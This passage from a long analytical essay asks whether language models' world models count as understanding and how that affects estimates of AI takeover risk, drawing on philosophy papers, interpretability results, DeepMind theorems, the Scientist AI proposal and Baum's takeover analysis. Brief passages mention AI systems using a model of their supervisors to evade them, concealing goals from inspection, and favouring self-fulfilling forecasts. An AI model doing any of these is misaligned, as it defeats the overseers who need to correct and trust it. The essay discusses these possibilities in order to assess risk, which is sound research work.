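Fragility is also likely to be temporary. More varied training data made the taxi and Othello networks far more robust, and writing out their reasoning greatly improved models' performance on the hardest translation task. Developers have commercial reasons to make such improvements, because customers want systems that can finish long tasks. The improvements would make a system's behaviour easier to predict, but they would also remove one obstacle to its carrying out a harmful plan.

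## Philosophical arguments about whether a world model is understanding

The evidence that some networks build world models counts against the mechanism claim. Whether it also shows that a model understands anything depends on what understanding is, which philosophers and linguists disagree about. The meaning claim rests mainly on an argument in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, a year before the phrase "stochastic parrot" appeared.

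### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Let $E$ be the set of expressions and $I$ the set of communicative intents, which are the things people want to achieve by speaking, such as getting someone to open a window. Meaning is a relation between the two:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Each pair $(e, i)$ in $M$ links an expression $e$ to an intent $i$ it can convey, and understanding $e$ means retrieving $i$ from it. Speakers and listeners also rely on conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across uses. A listener works out the conventional meaning first, then uses knowledge of the situation and the speaker to guess the intent. Intents and conventional meanings both connect language to something outside it. Bender and Koller define a language model as any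 system trained only to predict strings, so it receives only expressions, and they conclude that it cannot learn $M$.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

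O manages small talk well, because its purpose is mainly social and the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with building it. O has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with an object, so it couldn't build one. It notices that the message resembles earlier ones about mangoes and nails, so it sends B's usual reply to those, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, but only because she takes it as the opinion of someone who understood her. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O doesn't know what she means, so it can't help. Bender and Koller gave A's question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

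Bender and Koller give a second example from the programming language Java, where a program's meaning is the output it produces for each input. A hypothetical model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any outputs, and then asked to run a program. They admit that the test seems unfair, and say this is their point, because the training data lack the necessary information. Colleagues objected that public code includes unit tests, which state the output a given input should produce. Bender and Koller conceded that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them.

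### What the Othello results refute

Bender and Koller's octopus argument combines a definition of meaning with a prediction that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They reason that people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

Othello-GPT undermines this reasoning. It was also given only form, yet it made legal moves in a quarter of the game tree that its training data left out, and its predictions followed edited boards that no real game could produce. A system given only form can therefore work out part of the process that produced the text, rather than just memorise replies or match similar messages. The result also weakens Bender and Koller's answer about unit tests. Each move in an Othello record works rather like a unit test, because it shows that the move was legal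 on the board produced by the earlier moves, yet nobody equipped Othello-GPT to interpret moves this way.

The definition still stands, however, because the rules and the list of moves fully determine the board, so a network can recover it without contact with anything outside the text. If the players had used coins showing heads and tails instead of discs, the records would be the same and so would the network, so nothing inside it connects "mine" and "yours" with discs rather than coins. Llama-2's map of places includes real cities such as Los Angeles, but the model received the city's name and everything it learned about its location as text.

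Bender and Koller anticipated the appeal to internal representations and replied that these capture similarity between words, which is "only a weak reflection of actual meaning". A representation of a board that a network updates and uses captures more than word similarity, but it still isn't a communicative intent.

Their argument is also narrower than its popular use suggests. They exempt systems whose training data go beyond form, for example by pairing text with photographs. Developers now train many chatbots on images as well as text, and on human judgements of their answers, so the strict argument doesn't cover these chatbots.

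### Meaning from conceptual role

One reply is that meaning doesn't depend on reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that people understand "justice", which has no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine", which cannot have one. Their main example is the postage stamp. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house for huge packages, or stamps that exist only online. Nobody considers all these objects when learning the term. The stamps share a role: someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the post will deliver it.

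Conceptual role theory holds that a term gets its meaning from its relations to other terms, such as "payment", "letter" and "delivery", so a model that relates these terms correctly has acquired part of their meaning. Piantadosi and Hill compare the octopus to people who don't know that water is H₂O but still mean something by the word "water". Similarly, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like but knows other parts of the concept's role.

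Piantadosi and Hill think that text can teach these roles because human concepts produced the text, just as one can infer gravity from the movements of the moon. But in the later experiment on planetary orbits, the network made almost perfect predictions without relying on Newton's law. A model might likewise predict text using different relations from the ones people use. Piantadosi and Hill accept that only examining a model's internal states can show which relations it has, and they don't claim that models' concepts fully match human ones.

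Much of their own evidence concerned similarity, such as the finding that a model trained on text had recovered the main geometry of colours. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role theories traditionally require more, including sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them. The later experiment that replaced France with China inside Claude comes closer to this standard, because one edit changed the answers to several questions.

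### Reference inherited from other speakers

Another reply accepts that meaning requires reference but denies that speakers need any contact with what they refer to. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants whose path through sand happens to resemble the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

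Luke's only real information about Peano comes from a one-sentence article containing the same error. If his beliefs determined whom he was talking about, he would be talking about Gödel, and his sentence would be true. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that he refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano.

They also use the philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone discovers the chemistry, people on both planets draw the same inferences about "water", yet they refer to different liquids. This is a problem for the view that conceptual role determines reference.

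A language model trained on the article about Peano resembles Luke, because the text has a history that leads back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore reject the inference that a model trained only on form cannot refer to anything. They leave open whether a model belongs to a speech community in the way Luke does, which might require at least an implicit intention to use words as others use them. They also describe Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber where his only contact with the world is a text screen. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!", most people would accept that his words referred to things outside. But Izzy is human, so someone who accepts this could still doubt that a model has the necessary intention.

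Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that intentions are indispensable to meaning. In one of their examples, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment in a window for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Her listeners, who can see what it is, would naturally interpret her words in the way that makes them true, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think she has said something false, because she meant the animal. The history of English can't settle which meaning she intended, since it includes both meanings of "bat". They extend the argument from ambiguous words to all words, on the grounds that any string of sounds could have had a different meaning.

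If experiments showed that a model's activations represented the animal when it wrote "bat", and that editing them changed how the model continued, then something inside the model would determine which meaning of "bat" applied. Critics could still deny that this was an intention. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, considers it a mistake to require such mental states. He argues that language, unlike thought, depends on a system that already exists, and that this can make a model's output meaningful even if the model has no thoughts about anything.

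### Three grades of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as grasping how things are connected. They distinguish three grades of understanding and look for evidence of each inside neural networks.

Understanding a concept involves connecting different appearances of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and that activates most strongly only for that bridge. When researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.

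State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and, in its more advanced form, updates them as things change. Beckmann and Queloz's main example of updating is Othello-GPT. They consider the objection that an expert could find jet streams in a climate simulation that has no variable for them, yet nobody would say the simulation understands jet streams. They cite the linear probes and the edits in reply, and add that the probes' directions are arranged somewhat like the board. The edits don't fully distinguish the two cases, because changing a simulated jet stream would also change the simulated weather. The idea that training selects a network's internal states for their effects, which they discuss in connection with concepts, may be a better answer. This selection gives the states a function they can perform well or badly, and nothing has selected the simulated jet stream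 in this way.

Principled understanding means grasping a rule that unifies many facts. Nanda and others trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which means that counting returns to 0 after 112, much as a clock returns to 1 after 12. The sum 55 + 71 = 126 therefore becomes 13. At first the network memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to convert numbers into angles and add the angles. Leaving out some scaling factors, it scores each possible answer $c$ to the sum $a + b$ as

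$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where $k$ takes five different values. For 55 + 71, every term equals 1 when $c$ is 13. A term with $k = 1$ would give the wrong answer 14 a score of 0.998, but one with $k = 40$, for instance, would give it −0.61. Adding several terms therefore singles out the right answer. The network had replaced a table of memorised sums with a method that works for all of them.

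Beckmann and Queloz describe real language models as a "motley mix", in which mechanisms like these run alongside memorised text and crude shortcuts that can overwhelm them. In one case, researchers found a circuit that processes the logic of an argument correctly, but the models were still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were implausible. Beckmann and Queloz also thought models were weaker at discovering a new rule on the spot, which the ARC-AGI puzzles require. This weakness is now less clear, because the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that this model scored 97.5% on the first version of the puzzles.

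### Tracking states without explaining them

Ng wrote in 2023 that language models build world models complex enough that he would say they understand the world to some extent, and he cited Othello-GPT as compelling evidence. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) cite his statement as an example of an inference they reject. They argue that tracking states and the rules by which states change falls short of human understanding, though they don't deny that AI models could understand things.

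The first case comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that stand up again after falling. To find out whether 641 is prime, an operator places 641 dominoes in a row and tips the first. Dominoes fall along one path if the machine finds a divisor and along another if it finds none. Suppose someone asks why a domino on the first path never falls. Using only a model of the dominoes, we could answer only that none of its neighbours fell. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, but this is not the state of any domino.

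The mathematician Henri Poincaré made a similar distinction between checking each step of a proof and seeing why the steps come in that order. Don Zagier found a one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares (13, for example, is 4 + 9). Many mathematicians can easily verify this proof but struggle to understand it. Gupta and Pruthi's last case, also discussed by the philosopher Karl Popper, is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. A student can picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits without understanding the theory, because that requires knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

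A defender of world models could include "641 is prime" among the states. Gupta and Pruthi respond that if any abstraction can count as a state, the theory fits every possible result and explains very little. That criticism is fair when someone adds states after seeing the results, but an experimenter can name the state in advance and then look for it, as Li and colleagues' criteria require. For example, a researcher could train a network on runs of the domino computer, probe it for primality and find nothing.

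The understanding in these cases also has practical value. Someone who knows that 641 is prime can predict the machine's answer without following the dominoes, and a physicist who knows what a theory was meant to explain is better able to improve it. If AI systems lack this kind of understanding, they will probably be worse at research, and tests of research ability should reveal that weakness.

### Inferring thought from performance

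A *Nature* commentary published in early 2026 argued, based on what language models do, that AGI has already arrived. It held that the models have the breadth and depth of ability that people accept as general intelligence in each other, and contrasted them with "narrow" intelligences such as a calculator or a chess program.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, replies that this reasoning is circular. Engineers design language models to produce text that looks like the product of thought, so that appearance can't serve as evidence of thought. A model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, and in his view nobody should infer more than that. He accepts that the distinction matters less for tasks such as programming, where the code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish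 from one that can.

The circularity is a serious problem for tests in which a judge decides whether text seems human. It matters less for tasks that require more than plausible-sounding text, such as the exact translations between invented systems. Interventions avoid the problem because they test what happens inside the model. Salvaggio also describes language models as shuffling words, and the evidence from Othello-GPT and Claude counts against this as a complete account of the mechanism. But his main objection doesn't depend on that description. He considers intelligence an inner state that involves producing and resolving doubt, and a system could have an accurate world model without being in such a state.

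### Where the experiments matter

According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Ellie Pavlick argues that the question of meaning is ultimately empirical and that researchers should study models' representations to answer it. Whether she is right depends on which theory of meaning or understanding one accepts.

| Basis of meaning or understanding | Bearing of probes and interventions |
|---|---|
| The speaker's communicative intent | Little, because a world model is not an intent |
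| Conceptual role | Decisive, if they show which inferences the model draws |
| The history of words in a community | None, unless membership requires an intention inside the model |
| Grasp of connections | Decisive, but only for the task in question |
| Grasp of explanations | Insufficient, unless they find the concept that explains the case |

If a word's history is enough to make it refer, even a system that used only surface statistics might produce words that refer, so the experiments are unnecessary. The Othello results count most for people who already think that meaning or understanding consists in relations between internal states.

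### The chess engine

A chess engine shows whether the argument for catastrophic risk depends on any of this. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the result stands whether or not the machine understood chess. Under the Elo system, the expected score of a player rated $R_1$ against one rated $R_2$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_2 - R_1)/400}}$$

A network rated 2600, roughly the strength of Leela without search, has an expected score of 0.99 against a player rated 1800. The ratings come from game results, so the calculation doesn't depend on whether the network means anything by its moves.

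The premise of great capability concerns results, as in chess, so it could hold even if the meaning claim is true of every AI system. Bender and Koller predicted that a lack of meaning would eventually cause failures, and such failures would lower the risk. But people can test that prediction about capability without agreeing on a theory of meaning.

The premise of goal-directedness would be false by definition if a goal required the kind of intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye say language models lack. Salvaggio's "as if" shows why this wouldn't be reassuring. A chess engine that plays as if it wanted to win does so just as often as one that really wants to, so its lack of desires doesn't help its opponent. The premises about divergent goals and failed control also concern what a system causes and whether people can stop it. A system that didn't understand what people meant might misinterpret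 its instructions, which would make divergence more likely, but this would still affect the risk only through the system's behaviour.

One objection is that chess requires no communication, whereas an AI system might need language to persuade or instruct people. Bender and Koller's own account suggests that the system would not need to mean anything by its words, because readers supply the meaning. If the octopus had happened to send A workable instructions for a weapon, she could have built it and used it against the bear. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from outputs they consider meaningless. Someone who wanted to misuse a model's instructions could learn from them in the same way. Similarly, a chess player who cheats with an engine needs only good moves from it, because he supplies the purpose.

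The chess engine poses no catastrophic risk because its abilities are narrow and its operator can switch it off, not because it lacks understanding.

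## How much the finding should change a risk estimate

The experiments on Othello-GPT and Claude count against the mechanism claim, which is one reason people give for expecting AI systems to stay harmless. How much the result should raise someone's estimate of catastrophic risk depends on how likely they previously thought the claim was, and how much safer they thought the world would be if it were true.

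### The change when a claim turns out false

Let $S$ be the mechanism claim about the AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, and let $C$ be the event that they cause one within some fixed period. Anyone's estimate of $C$ then splits into two parts:

$$P(C) = P(S)\,P(C \mid S) + (1 - P(S))\,P(C \mid \text{not } S)$$

$P(C \mid S)$ is the probability of a catastrophe if the systems compute only with surface statistics, and $P(C \mid \text{not } S)$ is the probability if they don't. Once experiments refute $S$, only the second of these matters. Subtracting the old estimate from the new one gives the change:

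$$P(C \mid \text{not } S) - P(C) = P(S)\,\big[P(C \mid \text{not } S) - P(C \mid S)\big]$$

The figures below are invented to show how the formula works. Both readers put the risk at 0.02 if $S$ is true and at 0.10 if it is false.

| Reader | P(S) | Estimate before | Estimate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided about the parrot view | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Already doubted it | 0.05 | 0.096 | 0.10 | 0.004 |

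The same experiment changes an undecided reader's risk estimate ten times as much. Rosenberg's argument that AI systems are more dangerous because they are not parrots is therefore addressed to the right readers, those who told him they were only parrots. It has almost no force for readers who never believed this, however worried they are.

The change depends as much on the bracket as on $P(S)$. Someone who thinks AI systems will never have lasting goals, or that people could easily switch them off, might put the risk at 0.0002 if $S$ is true and 0.001 if it is false. With $P(S)$ at 0.5, refuting $S$ raises this person's estimate from 0.0006 to 0.001. The proportional increase is the same as the undecided reader's, but the estimate is still very small. For anyone who thinks systems that understand little are just as dangerous, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues they can be, both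 the bracket and the change are close to zero.

### Partial evidence

No experiment has refuted $S$ completely, because $S$ concerns the systems that might cause a catastrophe. Othello-GPT refutes the general statement that next-token prediction can't produce a world model, but leaves open how much of a chatbot's behaviour depends on one. Call such a finding $E$. If it bears on $C$ only through $S$, the change is

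$$P(C \mid E) - P(C) = \big[P(S) - P(S \mid E)\big]\,\big[P(C \mid \text{not } S) - P(C \mid S)\big]$$

Suppose the finding is four times as likely if $S$ is false as if $S$ is true. The undecided reader's probability for $S$ then falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and their risk estimate rises from 0.06 to 0.084. This rise is 60% of the full change. The other reader's estimate rises from 0.096 to about 0.099.

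The condition that $E$ bears on $C$ only through $S$ means that, once we know whether $S$ is true, the finding gives us no further information about the risk. Real findings often break this condition. The Othello experiments also showed that researchers can read and edit a network's representation of the board, which is encouraging for control. The study of Leela found signs of look-ahead, which is evidence about planning as well as about whether the network has a world model. The estimate should account for such effects separately, and they may move it in the opposite direction from the effect through $S$.

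### When measured ability makes mechanism redundant

An engineer who has just watched a 20-tonne lorry cross a bridge learns little from the drawings about whether the bridge can carry a 20-tonne lorry. The observation screens off the drawings: once the engineer has made it, they no longer change the probability. Measurements of what an AI system can do may screen off facts about its mechanism in the same way. If $A$ is the result of the measurements, the condition is

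$$P(C \mid A, S) = P(C \mid A, \text{not } S)$$

Suppose, again using invented figures, that the risk is 0.12 from highly capable systems and 0.01 from less capable ones, whatever their mechanism. Suppose also that systems with world models have a 9 in 11 chance of being highly capable, and systems without them a 1 in 11 chance. The risk is then 0.10 if $S$ is false and 0.02 if it is true, as in the table, but the whole difference comes from what $S$ implies about ability. If tests show that the systems are highly capable, the estimate becomes 0.12, and later discoveries about their mechanism don't change it.

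Direct evidence of what language models can do weakens the case for revising a risk estimate on the basis of probes and interventions. When Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021, arguments about how the models work were among the few ways to predict what they would be able to do. Developers and outside testers now measure those abilities directly, and there are records of what deployed agents have done. Someone who has taken this evidence into account has already made most of the adjustment that a finding about world models would justify.

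Knowing how a model works matters to a risk estimate when it helps predict abilities that nobody has tested. For example, one network was trained on random walks through a city's streets and another on the shortest taxi routes. The two performed alike in a test on ordinary rides, but only the random-walk network could cope with detours. Probes showed that it had a much more complete street map, and anyone who had seen that result could have predicted the difference.

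Tests can also miss an ability a system already has. An ordinary test would have understated how well Karvonen's chess network could play from random positions, but editing its internal estimate of the players' skill showed that it could play better. So the mechanism still matters for forecasts about future systems, unfamiliar conditions and hidden abilities. It matters much less for estimates of what a well-tested system can do in familiar conditions.

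### What general competence requires

Two theorems from Google DeepMind researchers connect mechanism to abilities more tightly than any experiment can. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considered an agent making a single decision that doesn't affect its environment, such as whether to carry an umbrella. An experimenter changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent must then decide well without further training.

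The theorem requires an agent to make good decisions after a very large set of changes, including fixing any variable at any value and choosing at random between several such changes. The best decision must also depend on the state of the environment, since an agent that should always do the same thing has nothing to learn. For almost all tasks of this kind, an agent's optimal decisions determine which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, for everything that influences the outcome. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, they determine an approximate causal model whose error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

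The proof uses the point at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose an umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 25%. The experimenter lowers the air pressure with probability $q$ and otherwise guarantees a dry day. If low pressure brings rain with probability $p$, the overall chance of rain is $qp$, and an optimal agent starts carrying the umbrella when $q$ passes $0.25/p$. So if an optimal agent switches at $q = 0.5$, it is acting on the correct value of $p$, which must be 0.5.

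The experimenter can then repeat the test, moving the needle of a barometer by hand instead of changing the pressure. The needle has no effect on the weather, so an optimal agent switches at the same point whether the needle indicates a storm or sunshine. Its decisions now show that pressure causes rain and the needle doesn't, which correlations alone couldn't show because both accompany rain on ordinary days. Richens and Everitt likewise say of the debate about language models that robustness requires going beyond surface statistics to causal relations.

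The later theorem covers agents that act repeatedly and change their environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assume an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent can be given goals of up to $n$ steps, including goals it can achieve in either of two ways, and that its probability of achieving each goal is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible.

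Here a world model means an estimate, for every state and action, of the probability $p$ that the action leads to a particular next state. This is more than the internal board of Othello-GPT, which represents only the current position, because it also covers what each action would cause. The theorem says that the agent's choices determine such an estimate, and that its error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

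For an action that works half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must have the probability of success right to within about 0.105 if it can handle goals of 51 steps, and to within about 0.011 if it can handle goals of 5,001. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of 5,001 steps must have it right to within about 0.03. Longer plans require more accurate knowledge because small errors about each step add up.

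The proof again finds a switching point. Suppose an optimal robot will pull a lever ten times and can achieve its goal in either of two ways: the door opens at most $r$ times, or it opens more than $r$ times. The robot has to commit to one option, and its choice of action shows which. If the lever opens the door 70% of the time, the second option is better at $r = 6$, where it succeeds with probability 0.65, and the first is better at $r = 7$, where it succeeds with probability 0.62. An observer who sees the robot switch at $r = 7$ can infer that the lever works between about 65% and 74% of the time. More pulls narrow the range, and repeating the procedure for every state and action recovers the whole model.

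Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is best but not how likely it is to work, so we can't infer useful limits on the probabilities from its choices. They then tested their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

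The theorem establishes less about mechanism than the paper's title suggests. It shows that the information in a world model is present in the agent's choices, but Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't show how the agent uses this information, or whether it plans with it. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, though Li, Viégas and Wattenberg saw no point in crediting a lookup table with a model of tic-tac-toe. No real system could store such a table for a complicated environment, so a compact internal model is the likelier explanation, but this practical argument is not part of the proof. The proof also assumes full observation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the harder cases of partial observability and stochasticity.

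If the result holds at least roughly for real systems, it gives a reason to think that the bracket in the risk formula is positive. A system that holds only surface statistics could not be competent at a wide range of long tasks, which a takeover would require. Let $G$ be the claim that a system has this general competence. Since $G$ can be true only if $S$ is false, refuting $S$ changes its probability to

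$$P(G \mid \text{not } S) = \frac{P(G)}{1 - P(S)}$$

With $P(S)$ at 0.5, the probability of general competence doubles. At 0.05 it rises by about 5%.

### World models without goals

The theorem shows that competence requires a world model, but having a world model isn't enough for competence. Othello-GPT, trained on random games, tracked the board almost perfectly but had no tendency to win. A weather simulation can predict a storm without choosing any actions. To act, a system also needs a way to rank outcomes and a procedure that uses the model to choose between actions.

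However, these additions may be easy to make. Richens and Everitt prove that a correct causal model of an environment is enough to work out the best decisions for any objective in it, and that an approximate model is enough for nearly the best. A company's flood-forecasting model therefore also contains the information someone would need to cause a flood, to the extent that its variables cover the causes. Having a world model makes each of these goals easier to pursue, though it doesn't indicate which of them a system will pursue.

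Whether a world model is part of an agent is partly a design decision. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use the term for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to simulate the environments in which AI agents work, and investigates both keeping it separate from the agent and having a single system do both jobs. The paper argues that predicting an environment's next state draws on reasoning and knowledge that agents also need, so developers have a reason to combine the two.

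The most ambitious plan for separating intelligence from agency is "Scientist AI", which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as an alternative to AI agents. They say that a system's agency depends on its intelligence, its affordances (the actions open to it) and its goal-directedness. Scientist AI would have a great deal of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two. It would have two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain data and a system that answers questions by calculating the probability of each answer, taking into account how uncertain the theories are.

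Bengio and colleagues worry that even a system like this could acquire goals or influence events by accident. For instance, an election forecast might change how people vote, and a system rewarded for accuracy could come to favour forecasts that bring about what they predict. They would therefore keep the training objective independent of the system's effects on the real world, and ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or can't affect anything. Other AI agents could submit their planned actions to the system, which would block those with too high a probability of harm.

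The proposal describes a system with a richer model of the world than any current system has, but designed to have no goals. If it worked, it would refute the mechanism claim as thoroughly as possible and still lower the risk. It is still only a research plan, so it doesn't show that a world model that rich can exist without goals. But nobody has shown that a world model produces goals by itself, and Bengio and colleagues trace dangerous goals instead to training systems to earn rewards, training them to imitate people, and people deliberately building agents.

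They also explain how easily someone could undo the separation. A user could ask Scientist AI how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. Repeating this makes the user and the system together an agent, so they want technical guardrails, security measures and laws to accompany the design. A world model without goals therefore protects against a system's own aims but much less against misuse.

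### The case for taking the refutation seriously

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) gives the best reason to care about exaggerated claims of models' weakness. Bowman saw fellow language researchers responding to hype by understating what models could do. Some cited a well-known 2017 demonstration as if it described the systems of 2020. It had shown that distracting sentences fooled reading-comprehension systems. On its two test sets, the best 2017 system scored 39 and 50 out of 100, but a 2019 model scored 69 and 77. In a sample of ten papers analysing the limits of language models, the typical paper appeared nearly three years after the model it studied.

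Other papers cited Bender and Koller as showing that language models perform badly. Bowman replied that this doesn't follow from Bender and Koller's argument. By their definition, a translation system that learned everything from text would work without meaning, even if it had a rich internal model of the world and used it to interpret every sentence.

He thought understating abilities was harmful in two ways. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to believe researchers who call it incapable, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. It is also hard to prepare for powerful systems, or to persuade others to, without admitting that the technology is progressing. In 2021 he described several arguments for catastrophic risk, including dangerous subgoals and flawed objectives. He wrote that none was conclusive but that all had survived simple attempts to refute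 them.

Bowman is mainly concerned with preparation, which the formula for $P(C)$ leaves out. If $S$ is false but governments and developers believe it, they will probably prepare less, and $P(C \mid \text{not } S)$ will be higher than it needs to be. Publicising the refutation could therefore raise a reader's estimate of the risk while lowering the actual risk. How much it lowers the risk depends on whether people act on what they learn, and Bowman doesn't try to measure the effect.

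The evidence also supports a more modest conclusion, that forecasts should be treated with caution. In 2021, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued that neural networks lacked the world knowledge to tell what "it" refers to in "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow", or in the same sentence with "quick" in place of "slow". By early 2023, ChatGPT could answer both. The earlier failure was real, but describing the system as a pattern matcher had made the failure look permanent.

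Optimists about models' understanding have made similar mistakes. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then wrote that the tower was across from St Peter's Basilica. This looked like an edit to a concept. But in further checks, the model didn't seem to identify the famous tower in Rome as the Eiffel Tower, so the change didn't work in reverse. Both cases are reasons to be less confident about what language models will or won't be able to do. That uncertainty may justify precautions, but it doesn't supply a number for the risk or support claims to know that the risk is high.

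### A risk analysis from 2024

*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024), by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, is an example of a risk estimate that starts from abilities. Baum listed seven characteristics that AI systems might need to take over the world and cause a catastrophe. He based the first six on a list by Nick Bostrom, and warned that they might be neither necessary nor sufficient. He then compared them with the models of the time, such as GPT-4.

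| Characteristic | Baum's assessment of the models of the time |
|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Possible in narrow areas such as coding, but people still drove progress |
| Strategy | A major weakness |
| Manipulating people | Some ability to deceive, limited by false or irrelevant statements |
| Hacking | Useful as a tool, but not able to run operations alone |
| Technology research | Helpful to human researchers, but prone to inventing false science |
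| Economic productivity | Made workers more productive, but probably unsuited to running an economy |
| Dangerous goals | Uncertain |

The evidence of poor strategy included a test in which GPT-4 had to write sentences that still made sense with their words in reverse order. It offered "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". Baum considered strategy probably the most important ability for a takeover, and concluded that the probability that these models could carry one out was low, perhaps very low. His comparison covers the systems of that period and is only weak evidence about today's.

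He combined the characteristics in a simple equation,

$$R = P_T \times P_K$$

where $R$ is the risk, $P_T$ is the probability that the systems are able to take over, and $P_K$ is the probability that they do so with catastrophic results if they are able. The mechanism claim enters both factors. Baum considered the possibility that language models recognise statistical patterns without understanding the world. They might then have no notion of escaping their limits to acquire resources, and so no dangerous goals. But he doubted that such models would be able to take over in the first place. Models that were aware of the outside world might have both the ability and the goals.

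Because $S$ affects both factors, a moderate effect on each can produce a large effect on the risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that $P_T$ is 0.10 and $P_K$ is 0.20 if $S$ is true, and that they are 0.25 and 0.40 if it is false. The risk is then 0.02 if $S$ is true and 0.10 if it is false. $P_T$ is 2.5 times as high in the second case and $P_K$ is twice as high, so the risk is five times as high.

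Baum's analysis also shows where screening off applies. He judged existing models almost entirely by what they had done. He couldn't observe future models, so he turned to arguments about mechanism, including whether deep learning (training large networks to find patterns in data) has fundamental limits, which experts disagreed about. He thought the risk from future language models was probably low, partly because he expected such limits, but he allowed for surprises and recommended monitoring systems for signs that they were acquiring the characteristics on his list. Those measurements would gradually replace the arguments about mechanism.

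### When a world model could lower the estimate

The examples so far have assumed that the risk is higher if $S$ is false, but it could be lower, which would make the bracket negative. Inspectors could examine a system's organised picture of its surroundings, and Richens and colleagues argue that their theorem guarantees capable agents have one to examine. Their procedure recovers this picture from the agent's choices alone, so it works even when a company keeps the network's parameters private. The recovered picture also becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks, which is when oversight matters most. If someone put the risk at 0.05 with $S$ true and 0.03 with it false, and $P(S)$ was 0.5, refuting $S$ would lower their estimate from 0.04 to 0.03.

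A negative bracket is hard to defend if $S$ would keep systems weak, since weak systems are easier to control than readable ones. It is easier to defend once tests have shown what a system can do. Suppose two systems write equally dangerous computer viruses, but researchers can inspect how one represents its task, while the other runs on statistics they can't interpret. The first is probably safer. Mechanism would then still affect risk after ability is known, and may lower it. But a system with a detailed model of its supervisors could use it to evade them, which could cancel the advantage.

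Inspection of this kind has so far succeeded only in small or partial cases. Richens and colleagues recovered complete models from agents in environments with 20 states, and left methods for larger systems to future work. Their procedure also assumes that the agent pursues whatever goals the experimenter sets. An agent that concealed other goals would break that assumption, and the recovered model would show what the agent's actions lead to but not which results it sought. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model of its environment, but identifying the goal fully requires observing the agent in several different environments.

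## What deployed AI agents have done

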